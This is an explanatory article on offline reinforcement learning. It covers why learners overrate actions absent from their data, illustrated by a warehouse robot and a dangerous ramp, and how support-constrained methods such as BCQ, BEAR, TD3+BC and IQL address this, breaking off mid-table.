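# Learning what not to do from data that never shows it being done

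## What does a learner have to go on when its data shows no wrongdoing?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record lists situations, what someone did in each, and how well it turned out. The program cannot try actions itself, so it has results only for the actions in the record.

This limit matters most when the missing actions are the harmful ones. Logs from careful drivers contain few crashes, and a collection of good answers written for an AI assistant contains few examples of dangerous advice. A program trained on such data may later be able to take a harmful action, and must then judge it, or at least avoid it, without having seen its consequences. Often nobody can run an experiment to fill the gap. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the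 examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose and a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates.

### A robot at a junction

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot carrying boxes to a packing station reaches a junction with three exits. Human drivers steered it by remote control for some months, and the warehouse kept the logs. Someone then fitted a statistical model to those logs to predict the reward for taking each exit.

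| Exit | Trips in the log | Average reward | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the main aisle | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B, a side aisle | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C, a ramp | 0 | none | 0.90 |

Exit C is a ramp where the robot tips over, so its true value is −10. The log doesn't show this because none of the recorded trips used the ramp. The model still gives the ramp an estimate of 0.90, extrapolated from trips through other exits. A program that picks the exit with the highest estimate sends the robot up the ramp.

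A *state* is the situation in which the robot has to choose, including its position and load. An *action* is what it does there, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. Some methods also keep a *cost*, a separate count of harm or broken rules, so that fast deliveries cannot make up for collisions. In the junction example, harm is part of the reward, which is why the −10 appears there. If a log contained no wrongdoing, every cost in it would be zero, and nothing in the data would lead a model fitted to it to predict a different cost for the ramp.

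A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded actions. Here it describes the drivers taken together, who chose A on 96% of trips and B on 4%. The *dataset* is the log, where each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

The *support* of the data is the set of situations and actions to which the process behind it gives some probability. A finite log can miss part of the support. If the drivers took the ramp on one trip in a hundred, a log of 104 trips would still contain no ramp trips about 35% of the time. If the trips are independent, seeing no ramp trips in 104 implies, with 95% confidence, that the drivers take the ramp on less than about 3% of trips. But it doesn't limit how often a robot would fall once on the ramp, which could be anything from never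 to always. From here on, an *untried action* is one that the dataset never shows in a comparable situation.

The *value* of an action, or Q-value, is the total future reward to expect after taking it in a given state. It has to include what comes later, since a pleasant aisle may end at a blocked door. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a standard tutorial on the field, write the value under a policy π in the usual recursive form, the Bellman equation:

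$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next action a′, which the policy π chooses in the next state s′. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. Suppose exit A gives an immediate reward of 0.15 and leads to a spot from which the rest of the trip is worth 0.50. If γ is 0.9, A is worth 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.60, as in the table.

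A learner that wants the best policy, and not just the value of an existing one, replaces the average over next actions with a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

The maximum includes every action available in the next state, even those no one took. So the guess about the ramp also affects the value of the corridor leading to the junction, even though the log covers that corridor well.

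### Trial, record and copy

A robot that learned by trial would soon drive up the ramp, fall, and replace its estimate of 0.90 with something close to −10. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a trial-and-error learner without prior knowledge or a model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They distinguish catastrophic actions from merely suboptimal ones. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, for example, but it must not hit a pedestrian even once.

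A robot that learns offline doesn't fall during training, so it also misses the correction that a fall would provide. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, explains that the learner does not know the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state and cannot test its predictions by trying them. The error in the ramp's estimate, which researchers call *extrapolation error*, stays at 10.9 until someone deploys the robot. This is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the safety of offline learning depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represents the actions that a policy would take.

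More data of the same kind does not help. A million further trips through A and B would give precise estimates of those two values but leave the ramp's value as uncertain as before. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the value of a policy into a part from actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes and a part from actions it never takes. The data determines the first part. Estimating the second requires further assumptions, and weak assumptions give only a range.

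Suppose rewards always lie between −10 and 1. If a policy picks A half the time and C half the time, A contributes 0.30 to its value and C contributes anywhere from −5 to 0.50, so the total lies between −4.70 and 0.80. Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that average outcomes change only gradually from one situation to a similar one. This would help if drivers had taken the ramp only with light loads. But the assumption fails when a robot can tip over, because a load slightly too heavy can turn a normal trip into a fall.

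A cautious engineer might therefore prefer to copy the drivers. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, and ignores reward. At the junction it would choose A on 96% of trips and B on the rest, for an average reward of about 0.61, and it would almost never choose C. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to find out which recorded choices worked, so it could move all traffic to B and raise the average reward to 0.80, if four trips are enough data to trust.

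A learner that estimates values can do more than pick the best recorded choice. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, imagines a help desk where one expert is good at calming angry customers and another at fixing display drivers. The learner can join the first half of one conversation to the second half of another, and so solve a case that neither expert solved. The same freedom to depart from the record also lets a learner choose the ramp.

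Copying from a record alone can also fail over long tasks, because one slip can take the copier into a state the record lacks, and from there it may go on making mistakes to the end. Levine and colleagues compare a copier that learns only from recorded states with one whose teacher also labels the correct action in the states the copier itself reaches. If each makes an error in 1% of the states it trained on, and a task has 100 steps, the bound on total mistakes is on the order of 100 for the first copier and 1 for the second.

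Even if the copier stays off the ramp, it has learned nothing about ramps. If the true value of C had been +10, the log and the copied policy would have been the same. Avoiding an action because it is unknown and avoiding it because it is bad can produce identical behaviour for a long time. The behaviour differs when circumstances change, for example when a fallen shelf blocks both aisles and the robot has to decide whether to wait.

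### Why the ramp is missing

What the robot should do in front of the fallen shelf depends on why the log has no ramp trips, and several explanations fit the same 104 rows. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the effects of treatments that some groups of patients never received. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a small table of patients in which all 15 members of one group took a certain action. The table fits a population in which everyone in that group had to take the action, but it fits equally well one in which 1% of the group don't take it and the sample happened to miss them. They write that telling the two apart requires background knowledge or assumptions. A fitted model can fill the empty cell, but only if we also assume that the model has the right form, and the 0.90 rests on that assumption alone.

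Apart from chance, the ramp may be missing from the data because it was *impossible* to take. If a locked gate blocked it all those months, the drivers made no choice about the ramp, so their behaviour gives the learner no evidence for or against taking it once the gate is opened.

The ramp may instead have been *unattractive*, perhaps a safe but slow detour worth 0.40 when the drivers had two better exits. The learner may then conclude that the drivers considered C worth less than A, but not that C is off limits, because the ramp would be the sensible choice if both aisles were blocked.

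If the drivers *knew it to be bad*, the gap in the log reflects their knowledge, and the robot should wait in front of the shelf. It should probably distrust other steep ramps too. Medicine has many such gaps. Zivich and colleagues mention penicillin, which doctors do not knowingly give to patients who are allergic to it, so hospital records contain few such cases, all of them mistakes.

The statistical literature does not separate the reasons an action is missing from the data in the way a learner of prohibitions would need. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) divides missing treatments into structural ones, which include illegal or medically inadvisable treatments, and practical ones, for which little or no data turned up. This division works well for estimating an effect, since illegal and inadvisable treatments leave the same gap in the data, but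 the two have quite different implications for deciding what to avoid.

The learner may also have evidence from an *intervention*, such as a supervisor taking over when a new driver steers for the ramp. Saunders and colleagues describe a scheme in which a human watches the learner, blocks catastrophic actions and substitutes safe ones, and the system stores every proposed action with a label for whether the human blocked it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar arrangement in which the learner also receives an extreme negative reward for a blocked action. Such labels give the learner direct evidence of what the supervisor thought of the ramp, but none of what would have happened there. A log that keeps only the actions the robot carried out loses this evidence, and some of the 100 trips through A may be ramp attempts that a supervisor cut short.

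Finally, someone may have *filtered* the log afterwards, as is common in robotics. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms and hands, most datasets lean strongly towards successful expert demonstrations, and their makers often discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only roughly. If the warehouse deleted every trip that ended in a fall, the absence of ramp trips is strong evidence against the ramp, but only for a learner that takes the deletion into account. Filtering also distorts the averages of the rows that remain. Suppose drivers took exit B six times and the warehouse removed two failures worth −1 each. The true average for B is then 0.20, not the 0.80 in the table.

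The evidence that would answer the question is therefore mostly outside the state, action and reward columns. It could be a maintenance note about the gate, a flag for each override, or the script that cleaned the log.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that in the standard set-up for language models, unlike in the usual reinforcement learning problem, the episode ends after one response. There are therefore no later states to value, and a single score covers the whole response.

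There are also far more possible actions than at any junction. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Almost no response appears in the data word for word, so whether a response counts as untried depends on which prompts and responses are treated as comparable.

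Developers train such a model in stages, each with its own data. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This is a form of copying in which the behaviour policy is everyone who wrote the text. Levine stresses that this objective does not reward success at a task, so a right answer to a mathematics problem gains probability only because people typed it more often than wrong ones. The web text includes wrongdoing, such as insults and bad advice, but the model learns to continue it like any other text, with no reward or penalty attached.

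*Fine-tuning on demonstrations* continues the copying on a much smaller and cleaner set of prompts with good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples, according to Lambert. A person who writes a good reply to a risky request doesn't record the replies they decided against, so the data shows only what the model should do.

*Preference training* brings in judgements. People, or other AI systems, compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons so that it can score new responses. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores while a *KL penalty* charges it for moving its probabilities away from those of the *reference model*, the version from which this stage began. For a prompt x and a response y, the aim is to maximise

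$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the charge. Lambert notes that this stage, unlike the demonstrations, also gives the model negative feedback about the kinds of response to avoid. Leading developers now run many rounds of such training, and they add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

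In this last form of preference training, the language model tries out new responses and receives a score for each. But the scores come from the reward model, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons. When a response resembles nothing in that set, the reward model still gives it a score, and that score is no better supported than the 0.90 for the ramp.

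## Why do ordinary methods overrate untried actions?

The ramp's estimate of 0.90 could just as well have been low. Another network fitted to the same 104 trips, or the same network with different random starting weights, might have given 0.30 or −2. But ordinary methods for learning values select the high estimates and use them to value earlier states.

### From a guess to a wrong value

A fitted value function returns a number for every state and action, but training constrains that number only where the log has data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, traced the resulting extrapolation error to several causes, the most obvious being missing data. When the same action can lead to different next states, the few recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities. Training also weights each action by how often it appears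 in the log, so the fit can be poor for rare actions that the new policy would take often.

They also give an example with two states, which can be pictured as a left room and a right room. Moving right from the left room earns 1 and every other move earns 0, so the best plan is to go back and forth. The log contains only that plan, with one move right from the left room and one move left from the right room. The learner values an action by averaging over recorded examples of that action. It has one example of each, so it gives "right" the same value in both rooms. With a discount of 0.9, "right" comes to 5.26 and "left" to 4.74, which are correct for the recorded moves. But in the right room the learner then chooses "right", which the log never shows there, and it stays against the wall earning nothing.

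Robots often choose quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle, and the guesses then tend to overrate extreme actions, because a function that rises towards the edge of the data usually keeps rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares recorded actions with the actions that a fitted value function ranks highest. The recorded actions averaged about 60 to 80% of the largest possible size, while the top-ranked ones were almost always at the robot's limit. If faster drivers delivered sooner, such a function would rate full speed highest, even if nobody had ever driven that fast.

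Ordinary methods pick the action with the highest estimated value, which partly selects for the largest error. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all truly worth 0, and its estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, and the largest of a hundred would average about 2.51. With a real log, the errors also differ in size between actions. Suppose nine of the ten actions have plenty of data and errors of only 0.1, and one is untried with an error of 1. The untried action then has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this effect can lead a naive offline learner to return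 a policy whose value it severely overestimates. A developer who samples ten responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score is also selecting partly for errors in the score.

The error then spreads backwards through *bootstrapping*, which means using the learner's own estimate for the next state in the training target for the current one. The corridor that leads to the junction has no reward of its own, so with a discount of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.90 for the junction, its target is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The correct value is 0.72 if the robot goes on to exit B, and −9 if it follows its own estimates up the ramp. All 104 trips in the log pass through the corridor, and each one trains the network towards 0.81. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* calls this *bootstrapping error* and identifies it as a key source of instability.

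One isolated error fades as it travels. With a discount of 0.99, about 37% of it is left after 100 steps. But if every state has some overrated action, each step adds a new error δ to the ones it inherits, and the total approaches

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. An average error of 1.54 per step can therefore turn into an estimate of 154 in a world where nothing is worth more than 0. The two rooms show the same effect on a small scale. If the untried move may enter the target, the value of "right" has to satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q. That gives 10 for a recorded move whose correct value is 5.26.

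The hundredfold limit holds when the learner can store each value separately. A function that shares its parameters among many states can do worse. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a worst case in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. In that case, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features describing an action and H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples, even though the data covers every feature. Che also notes that part of the error comes from targets the function cannot represent, and that more data does not reduce this part.

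According to *SMAC* (2026), inflated targets can also push the policy towards bad untried actions, and the estimates for those actions then enter the next round of targets. Researchers have worked on this loop for years, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still gives it as the reason offline methods hold the learner to actions the data supports.

### Learning from a record that was good enough for someone else

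Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much damage this does. Their main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forwards. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In each experiment, one agent produced the data by acting, and an *offline agent* with its own random starting weights learned from that data without acting. They ran each experiment five times with a discount of 0.99.

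| Dataset | Where the data came from | How the offline agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps of another agent's training, with strong random noise added to its actions for variety | Clearly worse than the agent that made the data, with unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | A million steps with weaker noise, while both agents trained on the same data as it arrived | Worse in every single run |
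| Imitation | A million steps by an agent that had already learned to hop well | Failed to learn, with value estimates that grew rapidly away from the true ones |

In the concurrent experiment, the acting agent learned to hop from the same data with the same algorithm, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the data was too poor to learn from.

The imitation experiment's data is the closest to a log of careful drivers, since almost all of it is good behaviour. The offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, because its network estimated high values for them. Plain behaviour cloning did better than every value-learning method on this dataset. The data therefore contained enough information to hop well, and trying to improve on the recorded behaviour made the result worse.

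The failure depends on how much of the task the data covers. On two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, the offline agent succeeded with 5,000 steps of purely random actions, because random actions can cover nearly everything in tasks that small. The paper then proposes an algorithm that keeps the learner close to the recorded actions.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, with data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms it tested did worse than both that policy and a standard algorithm that could play the games while it learned.

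Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), examined how much of this is due to bootstrapping. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games, then tested possible causes separately on a few of them. When they computed the offline agent's targets from the acting agent's estimates, the overestimation disappeared, but the offline agent still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. In another test, they started the offline agent as an exact copy of a well-trained player and trained it further on that player's games. Its play collapsed, even when they dropped bootstrapping and fitted the network directly to the total rewards in the record.

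They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. The network's estimates were good for the actions the player usually took and poor for the others, and an occasional overestimate was enough to change what the agent did. Likewise, an estimate of 0.90 against 0.80 is enough for the robot to choose the ramp, without any runaway values. Preference training for language models usually has no later states to bootstrap from, but on this evidence, that alone would not prevent the failure.

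### Why acting corrects the error and a longer log does not

A learner that can act will soon try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates, which an offline learner cannot do. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help a learner that acts, because they lead it to explore where it knows little. Underestimates last longer because the learner avoids the actions it underrates and needs deliberate exploration to discover its mistake.

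Ostrovski and colleagues found that when 10 to 20% of the offline agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap between it and the acting agent shrank considerably. With an even split, the gap disappeared. Other changes helped less. Training longer on the same data made the offline agent worse. A larger store of past games, with play from more versions of the acting agent, mostly delayed the decline. A steady supply of new games from one fixed player did not stop the decline either, because that player seldom tried anything unusual. An Atari agent can easily collect its own data because losing a life does no harm, but the warehouse robot would sometimes fall off the ramp while collecting its own.

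In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove that even with an infinite log, a method that doesn't fit a value function may choose a bad policy over a good one. The method estimates a new policy's reward by reweighting the logged rewards, so that choices the new policy would make more often count for more. Actions that never appear in the log contribute nothing. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, the good policy is worth −0.1 and the bad one −0.7. The method may return the bad policy if 60% of that policy's choices are actions missing from the log. Suppose each missing action earns −1. Together they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's −0.7, and since the estimate leaves them out, the bad policy also appears to be worth −0.1.

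Theorists measure this kind of gap with the *concentrability coefficient*. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contains that combination. At the junction, a policy that always takes exit B has a ratio of 104/4 = 26, so it needs a fairly large log. For a policy that always takes the ramp, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025) writes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible in that case without further assumptions.

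### Two warehouses with the same log

The reason is easiest to see with two warehouses that differ only in the ramp. In one the ramp is a good shortcut and pays +1. In the other the robot tips over and gets −10. The gate to the ramp was locked in both while the drivers made the log, so they took exits A and B equally often in each warehouse and got the same rewards there. The probability of any particular log is

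$$P(\text{log}) = \prod_i \pi_\beta(a_i|s_i)\,p(r_i,s'_i|s_i,a_i)$$

where π_β is the drivers' policy and the last factor is the chance of the recorded reward and next state. The product has one term for each recorded trip, and none of these terms involves the ramp. Every possible log is therefore equally likely in both warehouses.

A learning method produces the same policy from the same log, whatever network or training rule it uses. Someone who initially thought the good ramp was twice as likely as the bad one should still think exactly that after reading a million log entries.

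Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates such problems from ordinary sampling error because they persist however large the sample. The ramp's 0.90 would count as "wishful extrapolation", meaning extrapolation from untenable assumptions, which Manski lists among the ways researchers arrive at false certainty. Manski also knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which is a reason not to settle the matter by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the log.

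The robot still has to choose an exit. We can compare its options by *regret*, the difference between the best value available in a given warehouse and the value of the action it took. If it refuses the ramp, it takes exit B, which is worth 0.80.

| Choice | Regret if the ramp pays +1 | Regret if the ramp pays −10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | 0 | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| Refuse it and take B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

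Refusal is the *minimax regret* choice, the one with the smallest maximum regret. It is also the *maximin* choice, the one with the best worst outcome (0.80 versus −10).

Neither argument depends on believing that the ramp is bad. An engineer who is 90% sure that the ramp is fine should still send the robot through B, because the ramp's expected value is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.10. The ramp becomes the better choice only above about 98% confidence. If the robot can choose at random, taking the ramp on about 1.8% of trips minimizes the maximum regret. But this lowers it only from 0.200 to 0.196, and in the bad warehouse a robot tips over about once in 55 trips.

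The case for refusal depends on having something decent to do instead. Let k be the value of the best known action, and let g and b be the ramp's values in the good and the bad warehouse, with k between them. Refusing costs at most g − k and taking the ramp costs at most k − b, so refusal has the smaller maximum regret when

$$k > \frac{g+b}{2}$$

If the ramp is worth either +1 or −10, the robot should take it under minimax regret when waiting is worth less than −4.5. Suppose a fallen shelf blocks both aisles and the robot is carrying medicine that will spoil, so waiting is worth −6. Refusing the ramp risks a regret of 7 and taking it risks only 4, so the robot takes the ramp. Under maximin, it would keep waiting until waiting was worth less than −10.

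The usual complaint against maximin is that it refuses too readily. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker choosing between a new policy and the old one, and proves that in this setting maximin rules keep the old one regardless of the data. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic, and recommends minimax regret when assigning probabilities in advance is hard.

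In the ramp example, the possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead studies choices whose average rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so no action is a catastrophe. It compares rules that add a bonus to actions with little data, rules that subtract a penalty and rules that do neither. With a suitable bonus or penalty, all of them come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. Which rule does better in a particular case depends on which actions the data cover. If the data cover only bad actions well, a rule with a penalty picks one of those, while a rule with a bonus finds a better action among the rest.

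Xiao and colleagues still see a reason to favour caution. The cautious rule needs good data on only one good action, whereas the optimistic rule needs good data on every action worse than the one it should pick. When five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plenty of data, the cautious rule has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. Logs from competent drivers suit the cautious rule particularly well because they nearly always contain a good action.

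### What could tell the two warehouses apart

To do better than refusing by default, the learner needs information that differs between the two warehouses. One source is an assumption about the demonstrator. Suppose the gate had been open, and the drivers knew the ramp and would have used it on 5% of trips if it were good. With a good ramp, the chance of seeing no ramp trips among 104 would be 0.95^104, or about 0.5%. If the drivers would never have used a bad ramp, the same empty row favours the bad warehouse by about 200 to 1. This evidence comes entirely from the assumption about the drivers, and with the gate locked, the empty row favours neither warehouse.

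The learner could also combine a model of the world with a stated rule. A robot whose centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and 25 centimetres in front of its rear wheels tips backwards on any slope steeper than about 14 degrees. Given the building plans and a rule against tipping over, a program can reject a 20-degree ramp without any record of a fall. With only the plans, it could predict the fall but would have no basis for rejecting the ramp.

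*Similarity to known cases* helps if the warehouse has logs from other ramps, or from other robots on this one. Sachdeva and colleagues consider filling the gaps in a log with rewards extrapolated from observed ones, but the result then depends on how good the extrapolation is. They also consider banning every action missing from the log, but this excludes the best action if it is missing, even when there are many observations of similar actions in similar situations. But similarity also misled the learner in the two rooms, where the same move had quite different effects. The learner needs some reason to think that the features it compares, such as slope and load, determine the outcome.

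*Knowledge in language* covers many actions that a particular log lacks. A manual may give the steepest slope the robot can climb, and an incident report may describe a fall at another site. A language model trained on such text could connect both with this ramp, even though no driver ever took it. The text can be wrong or refer to a different robot.

Finally, the robot may be able to *ask someone*. A supervisor who knows the building can say whether the ramp is safe, and one answer covers all later trips. But the robot has to notice that it is missing information, and it can't tell this from the estimate alone, because a value of 0.90 looks the same whether it comes from a hundred trips or from none.

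## What if the learner may choose only actions found in its data?

A learner can check the log to see which actions anyone has taken. A *support constraint* lets the learner choose only actions that are likely under the behaviour policy, however high its estimates for other actions. Researchers have built such constraints in several ways, and some keep the learner's choices much closer to the logged actions than others.

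### Dropping rare actions from the choice

After finding that ordinary methods failed on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained deep Q-learning*, or BCQ. Its simplest form stores a separate value for every state and action. The training target for Q(s,a) is then

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a')$$

where the maximum covers only actions that the dataset D contains for the next state. They prove that if every action always has the same result and the log consists of complete trips, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In such a world, one record of an action is enough. Where chance plays a part, it isn't. If exit B paid 0.80 on half of all trips and −1 on the rest, its true average would be −0.10, but four trips in a row would still all pay 0.80 about 6% of the time.

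A log of steering angles seldom contains exactly the same angle twice, so for such actions BCQ trains a *generative model* G, a network that produces actions resembling the recorded ones in a given state. The model proposes n actions, a second network ξ adjusts each by at most a small amount Φ, and BCQ takes the result with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\; i=1,\dots,n$$

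With one proposal and no adjustment, this is close to behaviour cloning. With unlimited proposals and adjustments, it becomes ordinary value learning again.

When the actions are separate options, such as exits, the model can give each one a probability. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* therefore replaces the proposals with a threshold τ, relative to the commonest action:

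$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;G(a|s)/\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a|s)\;>\;\tau} Q(s,a)$$

At the junction, the drivers took B 4 times for every 100 trips through A, so B's relative probability is 0.04 and C's is 0. The same rule applies in the training targets, so it also changes the corridor's value.

| Rule | Exits allowed | Exit chosen | Target for the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.3 | A | A | 0.54 |
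| Threshold 0.01 | A and B | B | 0.72 |
| No constraint | A, B and C | C | 0.81 |

The paper used 0.3 in its experiments. At the junction, that setting gives up the better aisle.

The constraint removes C from the robot's options but assigns it no penalty. The value network still estimates the ramp's value at 0.90, so the robot would drive up it if an engineer later switched the constraint off. The constraint would also exclude the ramp if it were a good shortcut.

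In the tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, although plain cloning did better on expert data. When the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ clearly outperformed it, because the rewards helped to separate good actions from poor ones. On nine Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player, the threshold version beat all the other offline methods tested. But on most games it only matched how that player performed without its deliberate random moves, and the paper describes the result as closer to "robust imitation".

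### Matching the support or the frequencies

A constraint can limit only which actions the learner takes, or also how often it takes them. Suppose drivers chose among ten exits at random, and one was far better than the others. The log would contain enough trips to identify it. A learner that has to match the drivers' frequencies would use the best exit on only a tenth of trips, while one that may choose any exit found in the log could use it every time.

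*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* argues for the looser rule and introduces a method called BEAR. In theory, BEAR searches among the policies

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a|s)=0 \text{ whenever } \pi_\beta(a|s)<\varepsilon\}$$

which may divide their choices in any way among the actions that the behaviour policy π_β takes with probability at least ε. At the junction, an ε of 0.01 lets the robot send all its traffic through B. A frequency-based rule would discourage this. The KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is 0.04 between "always A" and the drivers, but 3.26 between "always B" and the drivers. For any policy that sometimes takes the ramp, it is infinite, so both kinds of rule exclude C.

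In practice nobody knows π_β exactly, so BEAR compares samples of actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\mathrm{MMD}(D(s),\pi(\cdot|s))\big]\le 0.05$$

The first part takes the lowest of several value estimates. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two sets of samples differ. A few samples are enough to show roughly where the actions lie but not to estimate their frequencies well, so with few samples MMD acts roughly like a test of support. Using four samples gave slightly better results than using ten.

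BEAR beat BCQ on data from a mediocre player, where BCQ's scores were often close to cloning's. It also learned from purely random data, where BCQ did poorly. But BEAR did much worse in later tests. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) lists a score of 0 for BEAR on all three datasets of a simulated kitchen robot, where cloning totals 154.5. On eight datasets for a robotic hand, BEAR totals 25.1 and cloning 104.5.

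### Paying for distance from the record

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see no fundamental argument for preferring one measure of closeness to another, and chose a very simple one. They took TD3, an improved version of the DDPG algorithm from the Hopper experiments, and added a term for behaviour cloning (BC). The resulting method, TD3+BC, maximises

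$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|\text{ over the data}}$$

The first term rewards actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the balance between the two terms the same if all rewards are multiplied by ten. The experiments used an α of 2.5. On some datasets, scores were lower when α was 1, which favours copying, or 4, which favours the value estimates.

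This penalty discourages actions outside the data but doesn't forbid them, so the robot can still choose one if its estimated value is high enough. Suppose every driver drove at 1 metre per second, the estimated value rises by 1 for each extra metre per second, and λ is 1. The objective for a speed v is then v − (v − 1)², which is largest at 1.5 metres per second, a speed no driver tried. If λ is 4, the objective becomes 4v − (v − 1)², and the best speed is 3 metres per second.

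Even on its own, the copying term can also lead the learner to an action that isn't in the data. If half the drivers steered 30 degrees left around a pillar and half steered 30 degrees right, the single angle with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is 0, which points straight at the pillar. BCQ's generative model avoids this problem if it has learned to generate the two recorded angles separately.

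### Learning values from recorded actions alone

The methods so far still ask the value network about actions that may lie slightly outside the data. *Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced, never does so while it trains. It learns a second function, V(s), for the value of a state, and fits it only to the values of recorded actions by minimising

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\eta-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

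This is a squared error with unequal weights. A recorded action worth more than V counts with weight η, and one worth less counts with weight 1 − η. The value of V that minimises the error is called an *expectile*. At η = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as η approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded action. With 100 trips worth 0.60 and 4 worth 0.80, the junction gets these values:

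| η | V at the junction |
|---|---|
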